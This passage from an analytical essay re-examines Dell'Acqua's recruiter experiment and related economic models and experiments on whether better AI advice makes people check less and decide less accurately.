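The results for the 85% AI hardly change. For the 75% AI, 7 mistakes would imply that recruiters followed a negative share of them. That is impossible, but the share is so close to zero that rounding could explain it. An error of 1.5 points in the recruiters' accuracy, about one standard error, would change selectivity by 4 points with the 75% AI and 6 with the 85% AI. None of these changes is nearly large enough to close the 34-point gap.

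### Selectivity without looking at the advice

A recruiter can be selective without evaluating the AI's recommendations at all. Following a correct recommendation and overriding a wrong one are the only ways to be right, so:

selectivity = accuracy when the AI is right + accuracy when the AI is wrong − 100%

The recruiter from earlier, who never looks at the AI, is right about 72.3% of applicants. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she is right 72.3% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, so her selectivity is about 45 points with either AI. Selectivity was well above this level for recruiters with the 75% AI and well below it for those with the 85% AI.

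Her selectivity is lower if she and the AI tend to make mistakes about the same applicants. Suppose she is right about only half of the CVs that the 75%-accurate AI gets wrong. To be right 72.3% of the time overall, she must be right about 80% of the CVs that the AI gets right, so her selectivity is 30 points.

There is some evidence that people and AIs struggle with the same cases. Berger and colleagues' averages across their 10 datasets imply that people without advice were right in about 73% of cases where the AI was right and 57% of cases where it was wrong. Their selectivity was therefore about 29 points before they saw any advice. Berger and colleagues also found that when one person correctly disagreed with the AI, a second person deciding without advice rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

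Taking advice can also lower selectivity, even when it makes people more accurate. Suppose the recruiter who never looks at the AI starts accepting a random quarter of the recommendations she disagrees with. With the 85% AI and independent mistakes, her results would be close to those of the real recruiters:

| | Accepts a random quarter of disagreements | Recruiters with the 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
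| Follow rate | 74% | 73.9% |
| Correct recommendations followed | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 46% | 48% |
| Selectivity | 33 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 74.4% |

So the results for the 85% AI are about what we would expect if people judged CVs just as well as recruiters who had no AI, but sometimes deferred to the AI indiscriminately. We can explain them without assuming that the AI made anyone's own judgment worse. The selectivity of 64 points with the 75% AI is much harder to explain, because deferring at random would bring selectivity below 45 points.

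### Less checking, harder mistakes or a measurement problem

The fall in selectivity fits Dell'Acqua's theory that people check a better AI less, since someone who reads less has fewer chances to notice a mistake. But given the reading times, any difference in checking probably arose because the 75% AI made recruiters more careful than usual.

Another possibility is that the 85% AI's mistakes were harder to spot. A better algorithm may avoid the obvious mistakes and make only those that almost anyone would miss. A recruiter who read every CV equally carefully would then catch a smaller share of the mistakes, and her selectivity would fall without any change in her behaviour.

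How well this explains the results depends on whether the two AIs made the same mistakes. In every 100 decisions, recruiters followed about 7 wrong recommendations from the 85% AI but only about 1.4 from the 75% AI. If the 75% AI made all 15 of the 85% AI's mistakes, plus 10 of its own, both groups received the same wrong advice on those 15 CVs. Recruiters with the 85% AI would then have followed about half of that advice and recruiters with the 75% AI less than a tenth, a difference that the difficulty of the mistakes cannot explain. Harder mistakes could be the main explanation only if the 85% AI was often wrong about applicants whom the 75% AI got right. This is possible, since different engineers wrote the algorithms, but Dell'Acqua does not report how much the two AIs' mistakes overlapped.

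Part of the fall in selectivity may also not be real. The follow rate of 53.1% with the 75% AI is suspiciously low, perhaps because of how Dell'Acqua coded following. If those recruiters actually agreed with 70% of its yes-or-no recommendations, their accuracy of 75.4% would imply that they followed 80% of the correct ones and 39% of the wrong ones, a selectivity of 41 points. If they agreed with 73.9%, as recruiters with the 85% AI did, their selectivity would be 36 points, which would leave almost no fall.

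### Eight mistakes and five

The recruiters may also have seen few different AI mistakes. If they all reviewed the same 32 scored CVs, the 75%-accurate AI made only about 8 mistakes and the 85%-accurate AI about 5. The claim that recruiters followed 5% of one AI's mistakes and 48% of the other's would then be based on about 13 incorrect recommendations, however many recruiters saw each one.

Dell'Acqua doesn't say outright that every recruiter saw the same CVs. He writes that each recruiter received "a packet of 44 job applications" and that together they reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés, but that total is 181 recruiters times 44, so it may count the same CV more than once. His analysis adjusts for which CV a recruiter was reading, which is useful only if several recruiters read each one.

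If Dell'Acqua reports the ordinary R², the results for time imply that there were probably no more than about 300 different CVs. The model behind those results estimates a separate effect for every CV but explains only 5.9% of the variation in how long recruiters spent. With 1,000 different CVs, it would be expected to explain about 1,000 / 5,184, or 19%, by chance, even if CVs made no difference to reading time. The low figure fits a single packet but doesn't rule out several. If everyone had the same 44 CVs but different ones served as practice, the 75% AI would have made about 11 mistakes on the scored CVs and the 85% AI about 7.

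With so few mistakes, one unusual CV can change the results a lot. Suppose one of the 85% AI's 5 mistakes was so convincing that every recruiter followed it, when only half would have followed a typical mistake. This would raise the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters followed by 10 percentage points and lower their accuracy by 1.6 points, which is more than the difference in accuracy between the two arms.

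Dell'Acqua's standard errors do not cover this risk. He clusters them by recruiter, which treats different recruiters as independent. They therefore measure how much the results would vary with new recruiters reading the same CVs, but not how much they would vary with new CVs, on which the AIs would make different mistakes. Adjusting for each CV's average difficulty doesn't solve the problem either, because a convincing mistake by the 85% AI affects only the recruiters who see it.

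Psychologists have the same problem when they show many participants the same words or pictures. Frossard and Renaud (2019), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, imagine many laboratories that each choose some pictures and measure how quickly people react to them. Each laboratory then tests whether reaction times differ between pictures whose file size is an odd number of bytes and those whose file size is even. By chance, the even-sized pictures in any one set will be slightly easier or harder than the odd-sized ones. With enough participants, almost every laboratory would find a significant effect, and half of them would find it in the opposite direction from the other half.

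Selectivity is exposed to this problem because it compares CVs the AI got right with CVs it got wrong, just as the laboratories compare even-sized pictures with odd-sized ones. The difference in overall accuracy between the arms is less exposed, since both groups presumably judged the same applicants. Frossard and Renaud recommend a statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples from larger populations. They mention a study of makeup and hormones that its authors retracted solely because it used too simple a version of this model.

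The published results give a rough idea of how large the problem could be for the recruiters. Dell'Acqua's model of whether a decision was correct explains 41.6% of the variation. The same adjustments explain very little of the variation in time, so most of the 41.6% probably reflects real differences in how hard the CVs were. If so, recruiters' accuracy on a typical CV was about 27 percentage points above or below their average. The average for 8 randomly chosen CVs would then vary by about 9 points, and for 5 by about 12. If the two AIs made mistakes on different CVs, luck alone could easily produce a 15-point difference in how often recruiters caught those mistakes. The implied difference is 43 points, so luck in the choice of CVs is unlikely to explain all of it but could explain a substantial part.

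Dell'Acqua could resolve much of this with a short table showing, for each CV that either AI got wrong, how often recruiters in each arm decided correctly. The results for recruiters with no AI would show how hard each mistake was to spot, and any mistakes that both AIs made would show whether recruiters responded differently to the same wrong advice.

### Relying too much or choosing badly

Most researchers describe these errors in terms of reliance. Raees and Papangelis use the common definitions, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Guo and colleagues argue that describing errors this way leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should rely on it more. But researchers who count the errors often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should rely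 on it less.

Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often people take the AI's side from how well they choose when to take it. They look only at cases where the AI disagrees with the person's own initial judgment, and compare people's actual performance with three other scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always using the AI or always using the person's own judgment, whichever is better.
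- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each case, and chooses between them accordingly.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the score of the same ideal decision-maker if she has to take the AI's side exactly as often as real people do. She takes it where the AI has the greatest advantage.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from taking the AI's side too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and people's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from taking the AI's side in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments.

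The averages from Berger and colleagues illustrate the calculation. In every 100 cases, the AI was right in 77 and people alone were right in about 69. They disagreed in about 34 cases, with the AI right in 21 and the person right in 13. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 20% of those where they were right themselves, making about 7 helpful switches and 2.6 harmful ones. If they never changed their minds when they agreed with the AI, this would raise their accuracy from about 69% to about 73.5%.

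An ideal decision-maker who always knew whether she or the AI was right would switch in all 21 cases and be right 90% of the time. If she could switch only as often as real people did, in fewer than 10 cases, she would be right about 79% of the time. People therefore lost about 11 percentage points by switching too rarely and 5 by switching in the wrong cases. Berger and colleagues also conclude that people make both mistakes.

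But this ideal decision-maker knows things that nobody could know in advance. If people couldn't tell when the AI was right, their best strategy would be to take its side in every disagreement, which would give 77% accuracy. Switching at random as often as they did would give about 71%, so real people would have chosen better than the ideal decision-maker. The size of each loss depends heavily on how much information about the AI's mistakes is available. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by treating the outcome of each case as knowable, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases together. They report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

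In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI. Explaining the AI's answers made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues' method changed that interpretation. They found that people sided with the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their accuracy very little. Nearly all the loss came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions.

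In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following it. People who were told how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than people who were shown the words behind its predictions, but a similar reliance loss. In the re-arrest experiment, people who made their own prediction first had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. The two groups were similarly accurate, so comparing their accuracy alone did not reveal these differences.

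Applying the method properly to the recruiters would require their unaided judgments, which Dell'Acqua did not collect. A cruder version uses the follow rate instead, and imagines an ideal recruiter who can recognise every AI mistake:

| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Best possible accuracy at the same follow rate | 78.1% | 88.9% |
| Points lost by following too rarely | 21.9 | 11.1 |
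| Points lost by following the wrong recommendations | 2.7 | 14.5 |

On these figures, recruiters with the 75% AI followed only 53.1% of its recommendations but chose which ones to follow almost as well as possible at that rate. They lost accuracy because they overrode the AI so often. Recruiters with the 85% AI lost more by following the wrong recommendations than by following too few. If the 53.1% figure is right, a firm might conclude that the first group needs to trust its AI more and the second needs help spotting its AI's mistakes. If recruiters instead agreed with 73.9% of the 75% AI's recommendations, they lost only about 1 point by following too few and 23.5 points by following the wrong ones, and both groups would need help spotting mistakes.

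## How better advice could reduce effort and accuracy

In Dell'Acqua's economic model, a worker weighs the effort of checking a recommendation against the risk of accepting a wrong one, so she checks a better AI less. A better AI makes her decisions worse if her checking falls faster than the AI's mistakes do.

### When it is worth checking

In the model, a candidate is either good or bad, and the worker hires or rejects. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth 0. The AI gives her a signal s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for bad ones. The probability densities of the signal are:

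for a good candidate: a × s^(a−1)

for a bad candidate: a × (1 − s)^(a−1)

The number a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, both densities are flat and the signal is useless. As a grows, the signals of good candidates cluster near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0.

Suppose half of all candidates are good. By Bayes' rule, a worker who sees the signal s should believe that the candidate is good with probability:

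P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

She can now go with the signal or put in effort C to learn the truth. C is between 0 and 1/2 and is measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision, so C = 0.1 means that the effort of checking cancels out a tenth of that value. Checking leaves her with 1 − C for certain. Without checking, she expects P if she hires and 1 − P if she rejects. She therefore checks only when P is between C and 1 − C.

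When the signal is 0.8 and the cost is 0.1, an a of 2 gives a P of 0.8, so she checks. An a of 2.74 gives a P of 0.92, so she hires the candidate without checking. About 8% of such candidates are bad, and she would have caught them all with the less precise AI.

Dell'Acqua's main theorem follows from the two extremes. With a useless AI, P is always 1/2, so the worker checks every candidate and is always right. With a perfect AI, she never checks and is always right. Anywhere in between she accepts some wrong signals, so accuracy starts at 100%, falls, and climbs back to 100%. He calls this a U-shape. (The formula in his proof scores an unchecked rejection by the chance that the candidate is good, when it should be the chance that the candidate is bad. This looks like a slip, and the argument doesn't need it.)

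The left side of the U depends on the worker being unsure about candidates to begin with. Suppose only 5 in 100 are good and C is 0.1. With a useless AI, she rejects everyone unchecked and is right 95% of the time. With a = 2, she checks about 12% of candidates and is right about 97.7% of the time. With a = 2.74, she is right about 98.7% of the time. Better advice raises accuracy at both steps in this example, and the first step also raises effort.

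### From a 75% AI to an 85% AI

We can compare the model with the experiment by calculating how accurate the AI would be on its own at even odds. If it recommends hiring whenever s is above 1/2, it is right with probability 1 − (1/2)^a. A precision of a = 2 therefore makes the AI 75% accurate, and a = 2.74 makes it 85% accurate.

Let s* be the signal at which P reaches 1 − C, so that the worker hires without checking above it. It satisfies:

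s* / (1 − s*) = ((1 − C) / C)^(1/(a−1))

By symmetry, she rejects without checking below 1 − s*. She makes a mistake only if a bad candidate's signal is above s* or a good candidate's is below 1 − s*. Each of these has the same probability, so:

joint error = (1 − s*)^a

With the 75% AI and C = 0.1, the right-hand side of the first equation is 9, so s* is 0.9 and the joint error is 0.1², or 1%. With the 85% AI, s* drops to 0.78 and the joint error is 0.22^2.74, or about 1.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of C, and its last two columns show the worker's accuracy minus what she spends on checking.

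| Cost of checking | Accuracy, 75% AI | Accuracy, 85% AI | Checked, 75% AI | Checked, 85% AI | Net payoff, 75% AI | Net payoff, 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 80% | 49% | 0.910 | 0.935 |
| 0.2 | 96.0% | 95.9% | 60% | 32% | 0.840 | 0.895 |
| 0.3 | 91.0% | 92.9% | 40% | 20% | 0.790 | 0.870 |

The better AI lowers accuracy when checking is easy, makes almost no difference at a difficulty of 0.2, and raises accuracy when checking is hard, because the bottom of the U moves. At a difficulty of 0.1, accuracy is lowest with an AI that is right about 85% of the time, so the upgrade moves the worker down to the lowest point. At 0.3, accuracy is lowest with an AI that is right about 75% of the time, so the same upgrade moves her up from the lowest point. The theorem shows that a better AI *can* lower accuracy, but whether a particular improvement does so depends on how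 hard checking is, which Dell'Acqua did not measure.

The recruiters' pay allows a rough guess at the cost of a check. If the $20 bonus was divided evenly over the 32 scored CVs, a correct decision was worth about 63 cents. At $40 an hour, ten seconds of a recruiter's time is worth about 11 cents, or 0.18 of a correct decision. If a check took about that long, the recruiters were near the middle row of the table, where the two AIs give almost the same accuracy. But the true cost relative to a correct decision could have been much lower, because the recruiters had already committed the hour and may have cared about their reputation as well as the bonus.

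The falls are also small, at most about 0.6 percentage points for this pair of AIs, however much effort checking takes. The standard error of the difference in the recruiter experiment was about 1.6 points, so the experiment could not have detected a fall that small.

### Advice that is only yes or no

The drop is small partly because the worker in the model sees how strong each signal is, so she checks the doubtful cases and accepts only those where the AI is very likely to be right. If she sees only a yes or no, she can't tell which cases are doubtful, and accuracy can drop more. Suppose C is 0.2 and every recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong. She checks them all and is always right. If that chance falls to 15%, she checks none, and her accuracy falls by 15 points to 85%.

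Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find the same kind of jump in a model of producing work rather than making decisions. The worker chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI's output is any good. In the simplest case, output rises in proportion to effort and AI help until the job is complete. Suppose each unit of effort lowers her payoff by 0.2, and the AI either does the whole job or contributes nothing. If the AI succeeds less than 80% of the time, an unskilled worker does the whole job herself in case it fails. Above 80%, she does nothing. Raising the AI's success rate from 75% to 85% therefore lowers average output from 1 to 0.85.

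They also hold reliability fixed and vary how much the AI contributes when it works. The effect on output depends on the production function p(x), which gives the output from a total input x of effort, skill and AI help. Each extra unit of input adds less than the last, and −p''(x)/p'(x) measures how quickly this added output shrinks. If this rate increases with x, making the AI more capable at first lowers average output, because the AI's extra help doesn't make up for the worker's reduced effort. If the rate decreases with x, a more capable AI always raises average output. Average output also doesn't fall if the worker can judge the AI's output perfectly before deciding how hard to work.

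The recruiters may have seen a score, a yes or no, or both, so it is unclear which version fits them. A score would let them save their attention for the doubtful cases, as in Dell'Acqua's model.

### The worker gains even when accuracy falls

At a cost of 0.1, the better AI lowers the worker's accuracy by 0.006 but saves her 0.031 in checking, so her net payoff rises from 0.910 to 0.935. Her payoff also rises at the other costs, and in this model it always will, because a worker who knows how precise the AI is can only benefit from better information.

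Lower accuracy can therefore result from a worker choosing to check less because checking has become less useful, rather than from a mistake or a lapse of attention. "Falling asleep at the wheel" is a misleading name for this behaviour, because a driver who falls asleep has not weighed the alternatives.

Whether her employer loses depends on who pays for the effort. A firm that pays for every minute of checking would prefer the 85% AI in every row of the table. A firm that pays a fixed fee benefits only from accuracy, so at a cost of 0.1 it would prefer the 75% AI.

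The gap grows if correct decisions matter more to the firm than to the worker. Suppose they matter ten times as much to the firm. If the worker considers the effort of a check equal to 0.1 of a correct decision, the firm considers it equal to only 0.01. With the 85% AI, the firm wants her to check about 83% of candidates, but she chooses to check 49%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a similar result for a worker who divides her effort among several projects. The firm wants at least as much effort on each project as she chooses to give, even when she judges the AI's abilities correctly.

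A firm can pay more for accuracy to keep workers trying, but the better the AI, the more this costs. In the model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the worker's effort matters only when the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 15%, the same effort corrects three fifths as many mistakes, so the reward for each correct answer has to rise by two thirds to keep her trying as hard. As the error rate approaches zero, the necessary reward grows without limit. This result extends one by Bastani and Cachon and applies when the firm bases pay only on observed accuracy.

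Dell'Acqua's second theorem suggests that a firm could also raise accuracy by misleading workers into thinking the AI is worse than it is. A worker who believes this will check more often, and because checking in his model always reveals the truth, her accuracy can only improve. If C is 0.1 and she has the 85% AI but believes it is the 75% AI, she checks about 75% of candidates and is right 99.8% of the time, but her net payoff falls to 0.923.

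### If checking does not reveal the truth

In the model, checking always gives the right answer, but recruiters with no AI were right only 72.3% of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is unrealistic and says he assumed it to keep the mathematics simple. He argues that with imperfect checking the tension would remain, but the U would become a J, with accuracy starting lower, dipping, and then rising above its starting point.

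The dip in human accuracy may occur with AIs much less accurate than those in his experiment. Suppose a worker who checks forms a judgment that is right 72.3% of the time, and that her mistakes are independent of the AI's. Checking then helps only if it could change her decision, so she should check only when the AI's verdict has a chance of being right below 72.3% − C, where C is the gain in accuracy that would justify the effort of checking. If C is 0.1, her accuracy starts at 72.3% with a useless AI and dips to about 71.3% with an AI that is right 59% of the time. It then rises to 79% with the 75% AI and 87% with the 85% AI.

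Changing the cost of checking would not make the better AI lower accuracy here. Even if checking were free, a worker with the 75% AI would be right only about 80% of the time. With the 85% AI, she would be right at least 85% of the time, because she could accept all its advice. The fall in accuracy at C = 0.1 in the table requires nearly perfect checking. If checks were right 95% of the time, the upgrade would raise accuracy from about 94% to about 95%.

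*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) has a simpler rule that leads to the same conclusion. A person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself, and should accept if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − (cost of effort) / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Because of the last term, she may sensibly accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than she is. But a recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time should accept recommendations from either AI, regardless of how much effort this saves her, unless she can tell which ones are doubtful.

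Recruiters without an AI also chose how carefully to read, so 72.3% may understate how accurate recruiters could be if they tried harder. But there must have been some limit to their accuracy. They were warned in the job advertisement that they would have little information about each candidate, and even the best algorithm built from the same survey was right only about 85% of the time.

The model also conflicts with the results in a more basic way. In the model, the worker either accepts the AI's verdict or learns the truth, so she never overrides correct advice and is never less accurate than the AI alone. Recruiters with the 85% AI often overrode correct advice and were more than 10 points less accurate than the AI alone.

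Saving effort by deferring to the AI therefore cannot explain why these recruiters did so badly. They would also have had to overrate their own judgment. A recruiter might glance at a CV, form a quick impression and trust it over the AI. Reading less would then make her overrides less accurate but no less frequent. Dell'Acqua notes that his model rules out this kind of overconfidence. Such overconfidence would also reverse his second theorem, because underestimating the AI would lead her to reject good advice.

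### Who makes the final decision

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) asked whether a good AI might make people "fall asleep at the wheel". They were interested in whether the person or the AI has the final say, which the recruiter experiment held fixed.

In their model, a firm has to choose a project. One project is best for the firm, another is best for the worker, and others would be disastrous for both. At first nobody knows which is which. The worker finds out with probability e, her effort. The AI finds out with probability E, at no cost, and recommends the firm's favourite. If neither finds out, the firm does nothing and gets 0.

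Let β be the value to the worker of the firm's favourite project, as a fraction of the value of her own favourite. If her own favourite is worth 1 to her and effort costs her e²/2, she chooses:

e = 1 − βE if she makes the decision

e = 1 − E if the AI makes it

The human tries less hard as the AI improves, whether she or the AI makes the final decision. She tries harder when she decides, because what she learns matters even if the AI has also found an answer. When the AI decides, her work matters only if the AI finds nothing.

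The firm may therefore want to leave the decision to the worker even if its AI is good. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time, β is 0.5, and the worker's favourite project and the firm's favourite are each worth 1 to the firm. If she decides, her effort is 0.75 and the firm expects 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88. If the AI decides, her effort drops to 0.5 and the firm expects 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

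The firm may prefer a worse AI even when it and the worker want exactly the same project. Its expected payoff is then E + (1 − E)², whoever has the final say. This falls from 1 with no AI to 0.81 when E is 0.25 and 0.75 when E is 0.5, then rises to 0.81 when E is 0.75, 0.87 when E is 0.85, and 1 with a perfect AI. The payoff falls at first because the worker alone bears the burden of her effort, and she tries less hard as the AI improves. If the AI has the final say and the worker's favourite project is worth at most half as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite, a better AI always helps the firm, because the firm has less to lose when she stops trying.

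Athey and colleagues identify two kinds of deliberately inferior AI that a firm might choose. An "unreliable" AI has the final say but finds the answer less often than it could, which gives the worker a reason to keep looking. An "antagonistic" AI leaves the decision to the worker but is biased towards projects she dislikes, so she works harder to avoid accepting its suggestion. Choosing either makes sense only if the worker's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality.

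### Lower accuracy without any saving of effort

A better AI can also lower the accuracy of someone who has no reason to save effort. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) considers a decision-maker who cares about how her answer compares with the AI's. When she is wrong, she would rather the AI were wrong too, so that she takes less of the blame, and when she is right, she may enjoy being the only one. The paper cites a study of tennis umpires by Almog and colleagues as evidence that being overruled by an AI is psychologically unpleasant.

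One of their examples has two possible answers, "no" and "yes", and "no" is correct 60% of the time. The decision-maker's own judgment is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. Under one set of payoffs that fits the example, she gets 1 for being right, −1 for being wrong along with the AI, and −3 for being wrong after overriding it.

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. When it suggests "yes" and her own judgment is "no", the answer is "no" with probability 2/3. Her expected payoffs are:

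override the AI: (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −3) = −1/3

follow the AI: (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3

She is indifferent between following the AI and overriding it, although overriding is twice as likely to be right. She overrides the AI if it is very slightly worse, but once it is even slightly better, she follows it in every case.

This disagreement comes up in 18 of every 100 decisions. Overriding the AI is right in 12 of them and following it is right in 6, so her accuracy drops from 81% to 75% when the AI crosses what Lagziel and Tsodikovich call the *dependency threshold*. Above that threshold she is as accurate as the AI, so she doesn't return to 81% until the AI reaches 81%.

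The *humility threshold* is the mirror image of this, and applies to people who gain more from being right alone than they lose from being wrong alone. Such a person starts to ignore the AI once her own judgment is good enough. In the paper's example, the AI is right 80% of the time. A tiny improvement in the person's own judgment, when it is about 75% accurate, again lowers her final accuracy from 81% to 75%.

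Neither drop occurs if the payoffs are symmetric, because the decision-maker then switches only when both answers are equally likely to be right. A firm could avoid the problem by punishing mistakes equally whether or not the AI made them too. The recruiters' bonus already worked this way, since it depended on their accuracy and not on whether they agreed with the AI. But they may still have worried about how overriding the AI would look, because many told Dell'Acqua that their main aim was to satisfy the client.

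Even then, this threshold would probably not explain the results. For someone who is right 72.3% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is an AI accuracy of about 66%. Both of the recruiters' imperfect AIs were more accurate than that, so the recruiters would have followed either one in every decision, and their accuracy would have risen from 75% with the less accurate AI to 85% with the more accurate one.

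## Other experiments that vary the quality of AI advice

Nobody seems to have replicated the recruiter experiment, so any further evidence that better advice can make people less accurate has to come from other tasks.

A good test would randomly assign people to AIs of different quality, give everyone similar cases, and let people work with their AI long enough for their effort to change. Most experiments lack at least one of these features.

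### Three AIs for detecting lies

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth, with a one-in-three chance of being right at random. Participants then learned that an AI had made guesses too. For each transcript, they could keep their own guess or submit the AI's, and they earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

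The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the arm. About half the participants learned its accuracy (20%, 40% or 60%) before making their final choices.

| | 20% AI | 40% AI | 60% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice, everyone | 28% | 41% | 37% |
| **Accuracy undisclosed** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's guess | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 26% | 38% | 48% |
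| Change from first guesses (points) | −5 | −2 | +10 |
| **Accuracy disclosed** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's guess | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Final accuracy | 25% | 44% | 46% |
| Change from first guesses (points) | +0.4 | +2 | +10 |

Final accuracy was higher with better AIs whether or not people knew how good their AI was, although the small rise from 44% to 46% could easily be due to chance.

Some of the rise comes from differences in how hard the transcripts were, because all three AIs were GPT-4. It had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, and Bhattacharya and colleagues made a "worse" AI by choosing more of the transcripts it had got wrong. People found those transcripts harder too. Comparing people's final answers with their first guesses accounts for this, and the change was still more favourable with the better AIs. However, each arm used only five transcripts, so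 one unusual transcript could have affected the results a lot.

These results are much stronger evidence about the effects of advice quality than about the effects of following advice. Participants who did not know their AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever AI they had, and they switched to its guesses about equally often. They also finished reading before they knew there was an AI, so they could not have read less carefully because the AI was good.

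### What disclosure changed

Telling people how accurate the AI was changed how often they switched to its advice, while the advice itself stayed the same. Switching fell by 8 percentage points for the AI that was 20% accurate and by 7 points for the one that was 40% accurate. It did not clearly change for the one that was 60% accurate, which was about as good as people expected.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that undisclosed bad advice pushed people below their own ability and that disclosure undid the harm, but the evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With the 20% AI, final accuracy was 26% without disclosure and 25% with it. The undisclosed group lost 5 percentage points and the disclosed group lost none, but the undisclosed group had started about 6 points higher, before the groups were treated differently. A group that happens to start with more correct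 guesses has more to lose by switching. With the 40% AI, disclosure raised final accuracy from 38% to 44%, though the disclosed group had started about 2 points higher.

Disclosure is also a more convincing instrument for following than assignment to a better AI. Participants could submit only their earlier guess or the AI's, so learning its accuracy could affect whether they were right only by affecting whether they switched. For the 40% AI, disclosure improved the change from first guesses by about 4 points and lowered switching by 7:

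4 / −7 ≈ −0.6

Taken literally, the ratio means that following the AI lowered the chance of being right by about 60 percentage points in the cases where disclosure stopped people from switching. That is hard to believe, because people and this AI were about equally accurate, so a typical switch should have made little difference. The 4 points are about 18 guesses out of 450, and luck probably explains much of the ratio. For the 60% AI, the first stage was only about 2 points, so we can't use the experiment to estimate the effect of following good advice.

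### The description or the advice

Dell'Acqua's recruiters received different advice and different descriptions of it. The lie-detection results suggest that when people get no feedback, the description has more influence than the quality of the advice on how often they follow it. Raising the AI's accuracy from 20% to 60% increased switching by 9 points when participants were told its accuracy, and by 3 points, which could be chance, when they were not.

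But participants who read that their AI was right 40% of the time did not switch significantly more often than those who read 20%. This somewhat supports Collins's suspicion that the percentages in the recruiters' instructions made no difference.

A better test of the description would give people identical advice but different accuracy figures for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Lu and Yin in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), however, some participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate and still replaced its answers with much worse ones of their own.

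Jones and colleagues studied what people learn from experience. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded participants 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Participants could learn how good the advice was, but only when they were told the correct answers. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had such feedback for only eight recommendations.

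### Trusting an AI with a good record

The fifth conversation comes close to testing whether good advice makes people careless. In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback, and the chatbot sometimes argued for a wrong answer in the fifth and last conversation even if it had been right in the previous four. Of the 40 students in the analysis whose chatbot had been right all four times, 24 were given a wrong answer in the last conversation. Their confidence moved towards that answer by an estimated 46 points. Among the 21 students whose chatbot had been right only half the time, a wrong answer moved confidence by about 23 points.

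A better record therefore seems to have made people easier to mislead, though the groups are small. The difference between the two records has a p-value of 0.026 when Jones and colleagues combine true and false claims and measure confidence, but 0.086 when they measure whether the chatbot won people over. They found that trust started high and fell when the chatbot made mistakes, so the always-right chatbot may have kept people's trust rather than earned more.

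This still does not show that better advice lowers accuracy. The students trusted a chatbot that had been right four times out of four, which would be sensible with most advisers because a good record usually predicts good advice. The experiment deliberately removed that connection by choosing the chatbot's last answer independently of its record. In ordinary use, people are more likely to be misled by a more accurate AI when it is wrong, but it is wrong less often. The overall effect on accuracy depends on which change is larger, which this experiment cannot measure.

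### Wrong answers on purpose

Other experiments randomise whether individual answers are right or wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

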